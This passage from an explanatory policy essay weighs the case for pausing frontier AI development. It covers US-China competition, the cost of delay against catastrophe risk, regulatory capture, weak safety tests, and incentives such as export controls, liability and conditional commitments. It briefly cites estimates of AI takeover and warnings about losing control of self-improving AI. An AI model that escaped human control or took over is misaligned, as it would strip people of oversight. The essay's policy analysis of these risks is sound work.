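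A lead of months over China would give the United States time to review one failed model, provided nobody steals the model's parameters, but not to pause indefinitely. China would have to join an indefinite pause, and it has the same worry about falling behind the United States. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, argues that if one side refuses to be bound, others have little reason to slow down alone (张 (2026), in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*). He would start with common red lines on loss of control and criminal misuse.

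### What would a pause cost everyone else?

Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose advanced AI would eventually save a million lives a year, and a three-month pause delayed this by three months. Then 250,000 more people would die. The pause would prevent the same number of expected deaths if it cut 0.25 percentage points from the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people.

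People who accept computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity will think a well-used pause could easily save enough lives to justify the harm from delay. But for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe below 0.25%, even removing the danger completely would save too few lives. The example also overstates the harm from a conditional pause, since people could keep using existing models that are safe enough. The objection is much stronger against a pause that lasts for years.

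### Is a pause a way to hold back competitors?

Sacks suspects the leading companies want "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect them from newer rivals. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai pointed out that Anthropic's June essay appeared days after the company reportedly filed confidentially for its stock market listing. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the June proposal was a genuine call to slow down. Anthropic's delayed training run is some evidence against these suspicions, but it is far from conclusive.

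A rule's effects matter more than its supporters' motives. A conditional pause would normally stop the leading companies first, because their models reach dangerous capabilities first, and smaller companies below the threshold could use the time to catch up. The unfairness would come later, when companies had to pay for the evidence needed to resume. If that evidence costs $100 million, a company with revenue of $50 billion will barely notice, but a start-up might have to leave the market. Public funding for small companies' tests would help, as would giving outsiders a say over the thresholds.

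Developing countries have a broader version of this complaint. A few rich countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital, according to World Bank figures cited by Qing Yuan. A pause that froze this distribution would be hard to present as good for everyone. A promise of affordable access to existing models might persuade some developing countries to support a pause.

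### Could a pause make people feel too safe?

If a model passes weak tests, or a company resumes after superficial repairs, the public may believe that someone has dealt with the danger. Algorithms could also keep improving unseen during a pause, and capability would then jump when it ended. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts two precedents. In 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on precautions for early genetic engineering. AI companies' incentives look much more like those of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 MAX when it was under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

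This is a good argument against letting companies decide for themselves when they have fixed a model, but a weaker one against pausing, because the same weak tests would be just as misleading without a pause.

### Those who want a full stop

Some critics think the 2026 proposals are far too weak. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but still let people use current, safe AI.

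When nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, Alaga and Schuett's conditional pause lets work continue until the model fails a test, while the MIRI proposal stops work until development can proceed without catastrophic risk. This is the central difference between them, and it is a serious advantage for a full stop because tests are poor at ruling out dangerous capabilities. But a government would have to accept large, immediate losses to avoid a danger that many officials still doubt, and nobody has specified evidence of safety that both sides would accept.

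Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but speaks for himself, takes a position between the two. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says he would probably slow down now, until companies and governments have the security and risk management needed to stop later. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Waiting for a failed test before pausing is risky on his view, because the inspectors, laws and agreements that a pause depends on may take longer to build than the dangerous model.

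Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that US Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, that people could lose control of self-improving AI. Wang's own request was much vaguer: he asked the industry to take "meaningfully different actions".

### What could change the incentives?

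**Export controls** can hold China back and so make it safer for American companies to slow down. Amodei wants to keep the controls while negotiating with China on safety. But the controls also make China less willing to negotiate. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China could respond by letting a suspended ban on mineral exports return, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

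Export controls on chips would give China more reason to join a pause if it could earn relief from them. For example, the United States could allow sales of some chips to data centres that accept inspection. The first sales should be small, because China would keep the added computing power if the agreement collapsed. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief behind the current controls, that whoever builds human-level AI first wins a lasting strategic advantage. If more officials doubted this, continuing alone would look less valuable and a pause would be easier to agree on.

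**Market access** gives large economies influence over foreign developers. Suppose a company caught ignoring a pause would lose $10 billion a year in European sales. That would be enough to deter it from cheating for a $10 billion gain, even if inspectors caught only half of all cheats, provided it also lost the gain when caught. The threat would do little to deter a company that earns almost nothing in Europe.

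Liability makes a company bear more of the harm it causes, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Sacks argues that the companies already face "massive product-liability exposure" for a damaging cyberattack and that this partly explains their interest in slowing down. If so, liability is already encouraging caution. But a company can't pay more than it is worth. A 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage is an expected loss of $50 billion, of which a company worth $1.3 trillion, like Anthropic, would bear at most $13 billion. Compulsory insurance could close part of this gap. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to preserve liability but agree that it isn't enough alone.

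**Public pressure** can change a government's position quickly after an accident. Within months of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany decided to phase out nuclear power, and it closed its last reactors in 2023. AI was already an election issue in the United States in September, and an attack that killed people would probably make it a far bigger one. But laws written in the weeks after a disaster may be crude, which is a good reason to draft the terms of a pause beforehand.

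Conditional commitments address a company's fear of stopping alone. Each company would sign a promise that takes effect only when enough named rivals have signed and an auditor can check them all. Anthropic's statement in June was a loose version, because it didn't name the rivals or define verification. A binding version would have to comply with competition law.

Such a promise works in an assurance game, where companies want to pause together. In a prisoner's dilemma it also needs penalties, because a company would be tempted to cheat once the others had stopped.

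The number of signatures an agreement requires also affects whether it takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and a quarter of a century later several still had not. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 countries, including rich countries responsible for 55% of all rich countries' carbon dioxide emissions, and took effect in 2005 without the United States. An AI agreement could start once companies with, say, 80% of frontier computing power had signed. A lower threshold would be easier to reach but would leave more rivals free to continue.
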